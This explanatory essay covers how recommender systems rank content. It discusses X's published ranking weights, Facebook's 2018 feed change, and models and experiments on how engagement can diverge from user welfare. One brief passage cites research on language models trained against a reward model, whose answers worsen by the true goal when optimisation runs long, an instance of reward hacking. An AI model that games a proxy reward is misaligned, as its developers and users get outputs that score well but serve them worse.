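# What recommender systems should optimise for: engagement, user welfare and the good of society

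## How a recommender system ranks items, and where its objective is set

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Social media feeds, search engines, streaming services and online shops all depend on these systems, and billions of people see the results every day. A single platform may run separate systems for its main feed, its notifications and the next video to play. The first recommender systems appeared in the mid-1990s to help people cope with the number of posts on Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum (Stray, *Beyond Engagement*, 2021).

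Every recommender system has an objective, the quantity its designers try to increase. On most large platforms that quantity is engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits that the platform records. Critics blame this choice for compulsive use, low-quality information and political polarisation. Whether they are right, and what could replace engagement, depends partly on how these systems work. A company sets the objective both in the formula that ranks items and in the measures managers use to decide whether a change to the system goes live.

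### From thousands of posts to one feed

A recommender system first gathers candidate items to rank. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, Facebook collects the posts that a user could see on opening the app. These are all the new posts from friends, Pages and Groups, except those the company has flagged as breaking its rules. X, formerly Twitter, has two sources of candidates for its default "For You" feed. xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the feed's code, calls them Thunder, which supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix, which searches posts from everyone else.

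To search everyone else's posts, the system must compare one user with an enormous number of items very quickly. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard method. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, and another turns each item into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total marks a likely match. For example, films could be placed on two scales, one from horror (−1) to romance (+1) and the other from comedy (−1) to drama (+1). A viewer at (0.8, 0.5) and *Titanic* at (0.9, 0.7) give 0.72 + 0.35 = 1.07. The same viewer and *Scary Movie* at (−0.8, −0.9) give −0.64 − 0.45 = −1.09, so only *Titanic* becomes a candidate. Real systems use many more scales, which rarely have names because the model works them out from past behaviour.

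A more elaborate model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted walkthrough of X's code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. These include whether the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.

The model learns all this from logs of what users did with earlier posts. These logs are incomplete, because users can't like a post that the previous ranking never showed them. They are also skewed, because posts near the top attract attention partly through their position. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that such distortions compound, since users' responses to each feed become training data for later rankings.

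### The scoring formula

The system now has a pile of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It gets one like this:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The system multiplies its prediction for each action by a number called the ranking weight, which people at the company choose. For example, a platform that predicts only three actions might give a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a hide (the user asking not to see the post) −50.

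| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Hide | −50 | 0.001 | −0.05 | 0.003 | −0.15 |
| Score | | | 0.25 | | 0.40 |

Post B goes on top. If the designers change the weight on a hide from −50 to −150, with the same posts, user and predictions, post A scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.15 and post B scores 0.05 + 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.10, so A goes on top. The order flips once the weight on a hide passes −125. It would also flip if the designers kept the weight on a hide at −50 and cut the weight on a comment below 5.

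A data scientist can check the model's predictions against the logs. If the model gives a 2% chance of a comment, about two in a hundred such users should comment. But nobody can use the logs in the same way to check whether a hide should offset 150 likes or 50. Somebody has to decide how bad it is to show people something they would rather not have seen, compared with how good it is to get them talking. The weights are therefore value judgements, even if the engineer who set them didn't think of them that way.

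The highest scores do not go straight onto the screen. On X, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, five adjustments follow the sum:

- The system squeezes any post with a negative total into a narrow band just above zero, below everything else.
- It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place.
- It marks down repeat posts by the same author: the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%.
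- It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75.
- It spreads out posts that resemble each other.

X narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and 35 reach the user after a final check for posts that X will not show. These numbers also reflect judgements, and the 0.75, for instance, reflects somebody's view of how much a user's decision to follow an account should count.

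### The weights that Twitter and X have published

Outsiders rarely see a platform's real weights, but in March 2023 Twitter released much of its ranking code, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found what looked like the weights in an accompanying text file. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports his reading that a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then responded to as 75. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* instead gives a reply a weight of 13.5, which is 27 times the weight of a *like*. The number may have changed between the two readings, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* records an update to the file after its release. A report to the moderators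 had a weight of roughly −369, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

Musk had promised to keep the code current, but X did not, as Social Media Today complained. X published a new release in January 2026, built around a new model, but researchers told Engadget that it did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand the platform. X released the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to a Russian security-news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker.

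The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026) reproduced the full list in *X published the real rules of reach*. The right-hand column below adds a calculation of how large a prediction each action needs to move a post's score as much as a 10% chance of a like does.

| Action | Weight, August 2026 | Prediction equal in force to a 10% chance of a like |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 0.25% |
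| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 | 1% |
| Following the author | 4 | 1.25% |
| Repost | 1 | 5% |
| Like | 0.5 | 10% |
| Click | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 | 12.5 seconds |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | 0.16% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.12% |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | 0.09% |
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0.02% |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The trade press missed this distinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, told readers that a copied link has 40 times the value of a like, and others calculated that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers also explain in a code comment that the weights allow for how often each action happens. Hardly anyone reports a post, so the predicted probability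 of a report is tiny and would never affect the order without a huge weight.

This makes it harder to infer a company's values from its weights. The weight of −234 on a report reflects both how much X's staff mind reports and how rare reports are, and an outsider cannot separate the two without knowing the typical probabilities. The list does show which actions enter the sum, and with what sign. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the apparent absence of predictions about lingering over a post, because people linger over trash they would never choose to share. By August 2026 lingering had a weight of 0.004 a second. That is small, but if the seconds enter the sum unscaled, twelve or thirteen of them raise a post's score as much as a one-in-ten chance of a like.

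The weights also change between releases. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracks each release with an AI model's help, though nobody else seems to have confirmed its figures. It reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 around the start of December. Mick took the latest change to mean that annoying a reader now carries a heavier penalty. But only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would leave it unchanged. Between August and December, the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight on a like, which had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, but rose from 2.2 to 2.8 times the weight on copying a link, which stayed at 20.

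Mick reports that the same releases include labels, added by X in November, for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that when a post gets the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards its rank, but Mick could not confirm that this feature was switched on. Such labels are needed because once authors know that replies lift a post, some will write whatever gets replies, and a reply becomes a worse sign that the post is good. Stray gives the general rule, often called Goodhart's law, that using a metric as a goal changes what the metric means.

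### The measures that decide what goes live

Two of those changes to the "not interested" weight were increases of exactly 10%, and the last was an increase of 5%. It looks as if somebody was tuning the weight by adjusting it, observing the results and adjusting it again. A list of weights cannot show which results they were observing, which matters at least as much as the weights themselves.

Large platforms commonly test a change before they launch it. Engineers give the new version to a random group of users, leave the others on the old one, and compare the two groups after some days or weeks. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Managers then use a few measures to decide whether everyone gets the new version.

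Suppose a team proposes moving the weight on a hide from −50 to −150 in the example of the two posts, and each user sees only the top post. Under the old weights, a thousand users see post B and produce about 50 likes, 50 comments and 3 hides. Under the new weights, a thousand users see post A and produce about 100 likes, 20 comments and 1 hide. If the company judges the team by comments, the change is a clear failure and the team drops it, but if the company judges the team by likes, the same change is a clear success. A company that looked at all three measures would have to decide how many comments it would give up to spare one user an unwanted post (here the change gives up fifteen), which is the judgement the weights were supposed to contain.

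The measure used to approve launches can therefore override the aims behind the ranking formula. If designers set heavy penalties for everything users dislike, but managers keep approving whatever raises time spent, the system will probably become good at raising time spent, whatever the designers intended. This can happen even if each approved change is tiny, once there are enough of them.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by researchers and industry veterans convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, says that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. It recommends that platforms publish their ranking weights and the metrics they use to assess the teams that build the ranking, and that they run some experiments for a year or more. X's list of weights meets only the first of these recommendations.

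### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook reworked its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", a much more ambitious aim than getting clicks. Stray notes that Facebook framed its research on the idea in terms of well-being. Because a server can't log meaning directly, the company had to operationalise the idea, or turn it into something software could measure repeatedly.

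Comments counted heavily in Facebook's measure. They are a sensible proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, because people comment on posts that matter to them. But people also comment on posts that infuriate them. When Allen read Twitter's weights in 2023 and saw replies at the top, he remarked, in a post that CSMaP quotes, that this was very similar to Facebook's measure. Twitter's formula had the same flaw, since *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* notes that a hostile reply counted exactly as much as a friendly one.

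Facebook's leadership knew that people could engage with posts they disliked. In a company note that same year, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Internal documents later disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen show the same pattern, according to Moehring and colleagues. Zuckerberg called the pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues disagree, because people who make posts learn from the ranking what to make. Neither the note nor the documents, as they describe them, isolates the effect of the 2018 change. The pattern concerns engagement in general and may well have existed before. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a formula that relies on comments will promote meaningful interactions, even if the people who chose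 that name were sincere.

### Why engagement became the default

Early recommender systems relied on ratings, not engagement. GroupLens, one of the first, asked Usenet readers to rate each post with a single keystroke and predicted which posts a person would rate highly. Netflix started with star ratings. But people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, Stray writes, so designers turned to data on what users did anyway. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

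Recommender systems collect much more data on users' behaviour than on their opinions. A user who scrolls past forty posts produces forty pieces of training data without trying to, but may ignore every survey and settings page. People who run recommender systems said at the workshop behind Stray's account that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control.

A click also comes within seconds of the recommendation that caused it, so the model can learn from it that day and a team can get a test result in a week or two. If the designers optimised instead for whether a user is still glad of the service next year, they would wait a year for each result and then struggle to tell which of ten thousand posts had contributed to it. De Pasquale and colleagues name sparse data and delayed feedback as the remaining obstacles to optimising for long-term satisfaction.

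Platforms that rely on advertising also have a financial reason to optimise for engagement. They sell their users' attention, so more clicks and views give them more to sell that quarter. Moehring and colleagues add that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers, so the pressure on product teams to increase engagement comes from well above them.

Stray points out that engagement also dominates recommendation at subscription services and at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC, because nobody uses a system they don't engage with. Even without advertisers, designers need a signal that is abundant and quick, and they need people to keep using the product. Advertising makes engagement more important and encourages designers to focus on the short term, but they would face much the same temptation to optimise for engagement without it.

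## Why people may engage with what they do not value

Engagement is plentiful, quick to measure and necessary for any platform's survival, but none of this makes it good for the people who engage. Anyone who thinks a feed serves its users because they scroll for longer assumes both that what people do shows what they want, an idea known as revealed preference, and that people are better off when they get what they want.

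### The case for trusting behaviour

The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. In the 1930s, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists would not need to talk about minds. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most now seem to treat a preference as a state of mind. On this view, a choice is only evidence of a preference, and it can be misleading.

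Engagement is still often good evidence of what people value. Someone picking a film could pick another or go to bed, and they know more about their own tastes and plans than any engineer does. If they keep picking thrillers, the simplest explanation is that they like thrillers. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on platforms and AI agents, notes that behaviour also has a practical advantage over ratings, because it doesn't depend on how each person interprets a five-star scale.

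Research on Netflix illustrates why it is natural to treat engagement as a sign of welfare, and why it may not be one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) assumes that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) has a model in which a poor recommender shows many users a popular default, while a better one shows each user the title they would like best, so more people watch something. In the model, the extra viewing comes from people who valued even their best title no more than not watching, until a fixed bonus for being recommended made them choose it. Viewing figures can't show what this bonus represents. If it represents the searching that the recommendation saves them, these users gain, but if it represents the pull of whatever is at the top of the screen, they might have been better off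 not watching.

The second part of the assumption can also fail. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs may lead people to prefer what is worse for them, as when a user clicks on a headline about something the article doesn't contain. But in the best-known model of how engagement misleads, people do things they don't want to do even without false beliefs.

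### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) open *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. The platform in their model, like the host, aims only to please. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, and removing the profit motive would not prevent it.

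The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's interests as the user's welfare. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues straight to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues use the word "moreishness" for the probability, p, that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

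A stripped-down version shows the problem. Suppose the reflective self decides only whether to open the app, and after each item the impulsive self carries on with probability p. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/(1 − p) items. If each item is worth v to the user, and the time it takes is worth c, then on average

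welfare per session = (v − c) / (1 − p)

The table compares three feeds for a user whose time is worth 0.8 per item.

| Feed | Value of each item (v) | Chance of continuing (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | +2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.95 | 20 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 20 | +4 |

A company that moves its users from feed A to feed B will see sessions double in length, and will probably consider the change a success. But sessions would also double if it moved them to feed C, so session length cannot show whether the company has doubled its users' benefit or turned it into a loss.

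In the full model, users also have a limit to how much they want. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Beyond that point the items are worth nothing to it but still take up time, and the user stays for another p/(1 − p) items, on average, before the impulsive self lets go. This gives

welfare = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c × p/(1 − p)

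session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose each item is worth 3 to the user, the time it takes is worth 1, and the user wants two items on average (q = 0.5). The platform then makes its content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
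| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | | | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement is highest at the point where the user gets no net benefit from the platform. If the platform pursues engagement any further, the user's reflective self refuses to open the app, which they compare to going "cold turkey". A team that tracked only session length would see repeated gains and then a collapse it could not explain.

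### Why anyone would return to feed B

In this model, the reflective self decides whether to visit a feed and knows what an average visit is worth, so nobody would visit if that value were −2. The model therefore explains people who delete an app better than people who open it every day and complain about it.

The second group has several possible explanations. People may open an app out of habit or because of a notification, without the reflective self deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues mention videos embedded on other sites, which users come across without deciding to visit. People may also misremember their visits. Bad visits may also be mixed with good ones. If three visits in four resemble feed A and the fourth resembles feed B, the average visit is worth +1, and a sensible person keeps coming back although a quarter of the visits leave them worse off. Some people have nothing better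 to do. For someone waiting at a bus stop, whose time is worth 0.5 per item, feed B is worth +4.

So a return visit is some evidence of value, but it may also be evidence of habit, or of a dull afternoon. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, try to separate value from impulse by timing. In their model every visit makes further visits more likely, in two ways:

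visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (impulse effect, fading fast + value effect, fading slowly)

Someone who binges on gossip might check the app again that evening and then lose interest, while someone whose skiing improved thanks to a video might keep returning for weeks. In most of the simulations, the impulse effect faded at a rate of 4 and the value effect at a rate of 1, so after one unit of time about 2% of the impulse effect and 37% of the value effect remained. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a platform can recover both effects from the timing of visits and then rank items by value alone.

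The proof requires the two effects to fade at different speeds. In simulations where they faded equally fast, the estimates of what the user valued and what merely tempted them were very poor. A compulsion that lasted for years would look like value, and the model excludes long-term addiction. The proof also requires that what users see does not depend on when they visited before, which is hardly true of a system that learns from every visit. The method also needs a lot of data. The experiment on fading speeds used about a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take a real person 56 years at fifty visits a day, although the paper suggests pooling data from users who behave alike.

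If the model is roughly right, a visit after a month away, with no notification to prompt it, is much stronger evidence that a user values the platform than a tenth visit in one day. A count of daily users doesn't distinguish between the two. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise that count by making every session moreish enough to trigger the next.

### Choosing between tempting and enriching items

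Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay, while Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item people pick. One of the three ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

In their model each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever option has the greatest pull:

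pull = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much enrichment counts at the moment of choosing. The options include anything the user could do off the platform. The table below gives made-up scores for the paper's own examples, with λ set to 0.25. Online gambling scores 1 for enrichment and 7 for pull, while revising for an exam scores 10 and 5.5.

| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull | Enrichment the user gets if the alternative is gambling | Enrichment the user gets if the alternative is revision |
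|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer on language models | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 (gambles) | 10 (revises) |
| *MythBusters* | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

For the gambler, the explainer is useless and *MythBusters* is the best choice. For the student, the platform should recommend the explainer because the student won't watch it. Offering all three videos is as bad as offering only the cat video, since the user will pick that one. Without temptation, an extra option would do no harm, because people could ignore it. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knew all these scores should always recommend the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, after the user has chosen between it and the alternative. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a related rule to outings, under which the system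 may suggest nothing if the trip is unlikely to be worth the journey.

No platform can observe enrichment or temptation directly. Anwar and colleagues propose to infer them by combining choices with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they pick one. Suppose λ is 0.25 for picking and 0.75 for rating. The cat video then has a pull of 8 and a rating of 4, while *MythBusters* has a pull of 7.5 and a rating of 6.5. For these values of λ, enrichment = (3 × rating − pull)/2, which recovers the 2 and the 6 in the table. A real platform would also have to estimate both values of λ, and Anwar and colleagues propose that it survey users about how enriching their alternatives are. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *The Inversion Problem*, use that name for any task of working back from behaviour to a state of mind that the data do not record.

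The method beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings in a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items. It also beat them on real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but those data do not show which recommended films people saw and passed over, so the authors simulated the clicks. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. Because users in both tests behaved as the model assumes, the tests are a fair check of the method but cannot show whether real people behave that way. The authors say the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than social media feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

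Ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, because tempting recommendations at least kept people away from something worse.

### How optimisation spoils a proxy

Even if a company finds that users who engage more are better off, engagement can stop being a good indicator of welfare once the company optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

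The model of the two selves shows how this can happen. Gripping programmes are often better programmes, so let each item in the earlier example be worth 3 + p instead of 3, which makes more moreish items more valuable. As p rises from 0 to about 0.29, sessions grow from 2 items to 2.4 and welfare rises from 4 to nearly 4.2. As p rises further, to about 0.85, sessions grow to 7.7 items but welfare falls to zero. The company's early check would have been correct for the range of feeds it had tried so far, but optimising for engagement took the company out of that range.

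The same thing happens elsewhere in machine learning. *CHASE* (2026), a study of what happens to content when ranking is the only target, cites work by Gao and colleagues on language models. Developers often train these models to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts how good an answer is. Gao and colleagues found that if this training continues long enough, the answers can get worse according to a separate reward model that represents the true goal.

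Ranking can affect what people make as well as what is shown, because people who make content respond to it, as those who write posts to attract replies on X do. *CHASE* describes a similar practice for search engines that write their own answers, where adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page can substantially change how visible it is in those answers. Once enough people add citations for that reason, a citation is no longer strong evidence that a page is reliable.

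Anwar and colleagues hope that their system would lead creators to make more enriching work by rewarding it. It might, but Goodhart's law applies to any measure that replaces engagement, so creators would also learn easy ways to get good ratings, such as begging for them.

### When engagement is a fair guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a result in engagement's favour. If no content is very moreish, and all of it is about equally valuable, then the feed that maximises engagement is nearly as good for users as the best feed available. More exactly, if p never exceeds α, and the value of every available feed's items lies within β of some number v₀, then the user loses at most

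2β × (session length on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

For example, suppose users of the best feed view ten items worth about 2 each, and the time they spend on each is worth 1, so a session has a net value of about 10. If α and β are both 0.1, maximising engagement reduces that value by at most 2.2.

The condition about equal value matters because engagement can mislead even when people don't act on impulse. A series of long instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but serves them worse. A catalogue of films that people choose deliberately probably comes closer to meeting the condition on moreishness than an endless feed of short clips on autoplay.

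Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to find out whether people use it on impulse or because they value it. It can survey people after their sessions to see whether longer sessions left them happier, and check whether a change that lengthened sessions also led fewer people to visit. It can suggest a break and count how many people leave at once, which would mean that they were staying only on impulse. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than that of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

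These conclusions depend on a simple picture of people. The model assumes that users do not change, although the paper notes that experiments on self-control point to habit as a major cause of overuse. If a moreish feed today makes people more impulsive tomorrow, the model understates the harm. It also judges welfare by the reflective self's preferences without much argument, and someone who enjoys an evening of cat videos might object.

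Users in these models never try to train the algorithm, though many real users do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who can. If tempting videos hold a user for twenty minutes and better ones for ten, the user has to turn down the tempting ones more than half the time before showing the better ones produces more engagement. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only users who look far enough ahead succeed, and the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. A button that signals disinterest makes training the algorithm much easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance.

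The most important assumption is that impulses are systematically biased. In the rival model in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), the reflective self picks the best option with some fixed probability, and otherwise the choice is random, with odds that depend on each option's weight. If those weights are unrelated to quality, impulse only adds noise that averages out over millions of clicks, and the best item still tends to get the most. Revealed preference would then remain a fairly good guide to what people value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) takes the opposite view, that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. Even if impulse started as noise, it might not stay that way, because a platform that keeps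 the thumbnails and headlines that win the most clicks steadily changes the weights.

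## How large the gap between engagement and welfare is

The models in the last section explain how people can spend hours on things that do them little good, but the numbers in those models are made up. Several research groups have tried to measure the gap in real users. Some gave people tools to limit their own use or paid them to quit. Others asked what quitting would be worth to them, or had them rate the posts in their own feeds.

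### Time that people would rather spend elsewhere

Someone who uses an app exactly as much as they want has no reason to lock themselves out of it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people would choose to lock themselves out. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit on the spot.

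Although nobody paid this group to set limits, 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them through the final weeks of the experiment. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

The economists also offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. It stayed 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. So using these apps is partly a habit, in that use now leads to more use later.

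The study's best-known estimate combines the two results. In the first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, which the economists treat as the direct effect of temptation. The payments imply that every extra minute of daily use, if it persists, creates about 0.49 minutes of further daily use through habit. So if T is all the daily use that temptation causes once habits have settled,

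T = 24.3 + 0.49 × T

This makes T about 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes a day that participants initially spent on the apps. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) round this to about one-third in their policy brief, *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*.

Unlike the 16%, which was measured, the 31% depends on the model, and one result doesn't fit that model very well. If habits work as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because people got tired of setting limits. On the other hand, most of the other assumptions the economists tried gave estimates larger than 31%. The sample is a bigger worry, since people who install a screen-time tracker after seeing an advert may be unusually keen to cut down. The economists also used the surveys to guide participants through choosing limits that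 matched their ideal use, and they expect the tool alone would have had less effect.

The loss in welfare looks much smaller than the loss of time. A payment of $2.50 an hour led people to give up 56 minutes a day, so about $1.09 an hour should be enough to make them give up the 24.3 minutes they would rather avoid. This means that the last of the unwanted minutes costs the user $1.09 an hour, while the first costs almost nothing. The average is half of $1.09, and the daily loss is

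(24.3 / 60) × $1.09 / 2 ≈ $0.22

The participants' choices implied nearly the same estimate. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, or 20 cents a day. Across 240 million American users, the loss is about $19 billion a year, two-thirds of Facebook's worldwide profit in 2020. But the loss per person is small, because for most of the excess minutes, people are nearly indifferent between scrolling and doing something else.

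Allcott and colleagues do not offer this as a full account of welfare. They couldn't tell how the effects would build up over time. After a year of lighter use, people might find more peace of mind, or might regret losing touch with friends. Individuals also differ widely from the average. In their model, temptation adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The figures depend on what users themselves would choose in advance, so they would not include a harm that users never notice.

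### How people feel after they quit

Another way to look for such harms is to have people stop using the app and ask them how they feel. In an experiment that Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow published in 2020, people who deactivated Facebook spent 60 fewer minutes a day on it for 27 days, and their score on a well-being survey rose by 0.09 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

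*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a version about twenty times as large, run in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off it for just the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same sort of study. Afterwards, they asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

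Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the group that left Facebook for longer, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which could be luck. The researchers examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, and after they adjusted for that number, the Instagram result missed the threshold they had set in advance. For comparison, the average psychological treatment in a review they cite improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

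People who used Facebook every day felt slightly better without it, which suggests that engagement is not a reliable sign of welfare. But mood is not all that people want from social media, and someone might gladly put up with some anxiety to follow an election.

The experiment also could not show what life is like with less social media, because people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. If those apps affect people much as Facebook does, quitting Facebook would change little even if all of them were bad for people. The experiment included only people who would quit for $25 a week, which probably excluded those who care most about the platform. The larger effects among over-35s on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram come from comparisons the researchers had not planned. Meta employees were among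 the authors, although the outside academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

In these experiments individuals quit while almost everyone they knew carried on. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this matters a great deal, because a student who leaves TikTok while their friends stay may feel left out. In the summer of 2023 they asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Some of the choices could take effect with real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

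| Situation | TikTok, average answer | Instagram, average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student quits after the researchers have offered the other participants at the university money to quit | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. They would prefer that nobody used it, though all of them had used it in the past month.

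Economists usually measure the benefit of a product by its consumer surplus, the difference between what it is worth to people and what they pay. For a free app, they find out how much money people want in return for giving it up. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this calculation holds everyone else's behaviour fixed:

ordinary surplus = value of using the app while others use it − value of not using it while others use it

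To find out whether people are better off because the app exists, one has to compare their lives with a world in which nobody uses it:

surplus from the app's existence = value of using the app while others use it − value when nobody uses it

Compared with a world where nobody uses TikTok, the average student is $24 worse off using it while others do. The ordinary surplus, which is the gain from using the app given that others use it, is $55, so a student who stayed off while others used it would be $79 worse off (−$24 − $55 = −$79). The student therefore stays on TikTok, and the ordinary measure counts this as a benefit of $55.

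A company can therefore raise its measured consumer surplus by making life worse for people who don't use its product. The paper's example is the green bubbles on iPhones, which mark messages from people with other phones and have become a source of stigma among teenagers.

People can be caught in this trap without lacking self-control. A student can weigh everything up correctly and still open TikTok every day, so a tool for limiting one's own use would not help. The problem might not show up in the timing of visits either. Agarwal and colleagues treat the part of people's tendency to return that fades slowly as a sign of value, but a fear of missing out could also bring people back for years.

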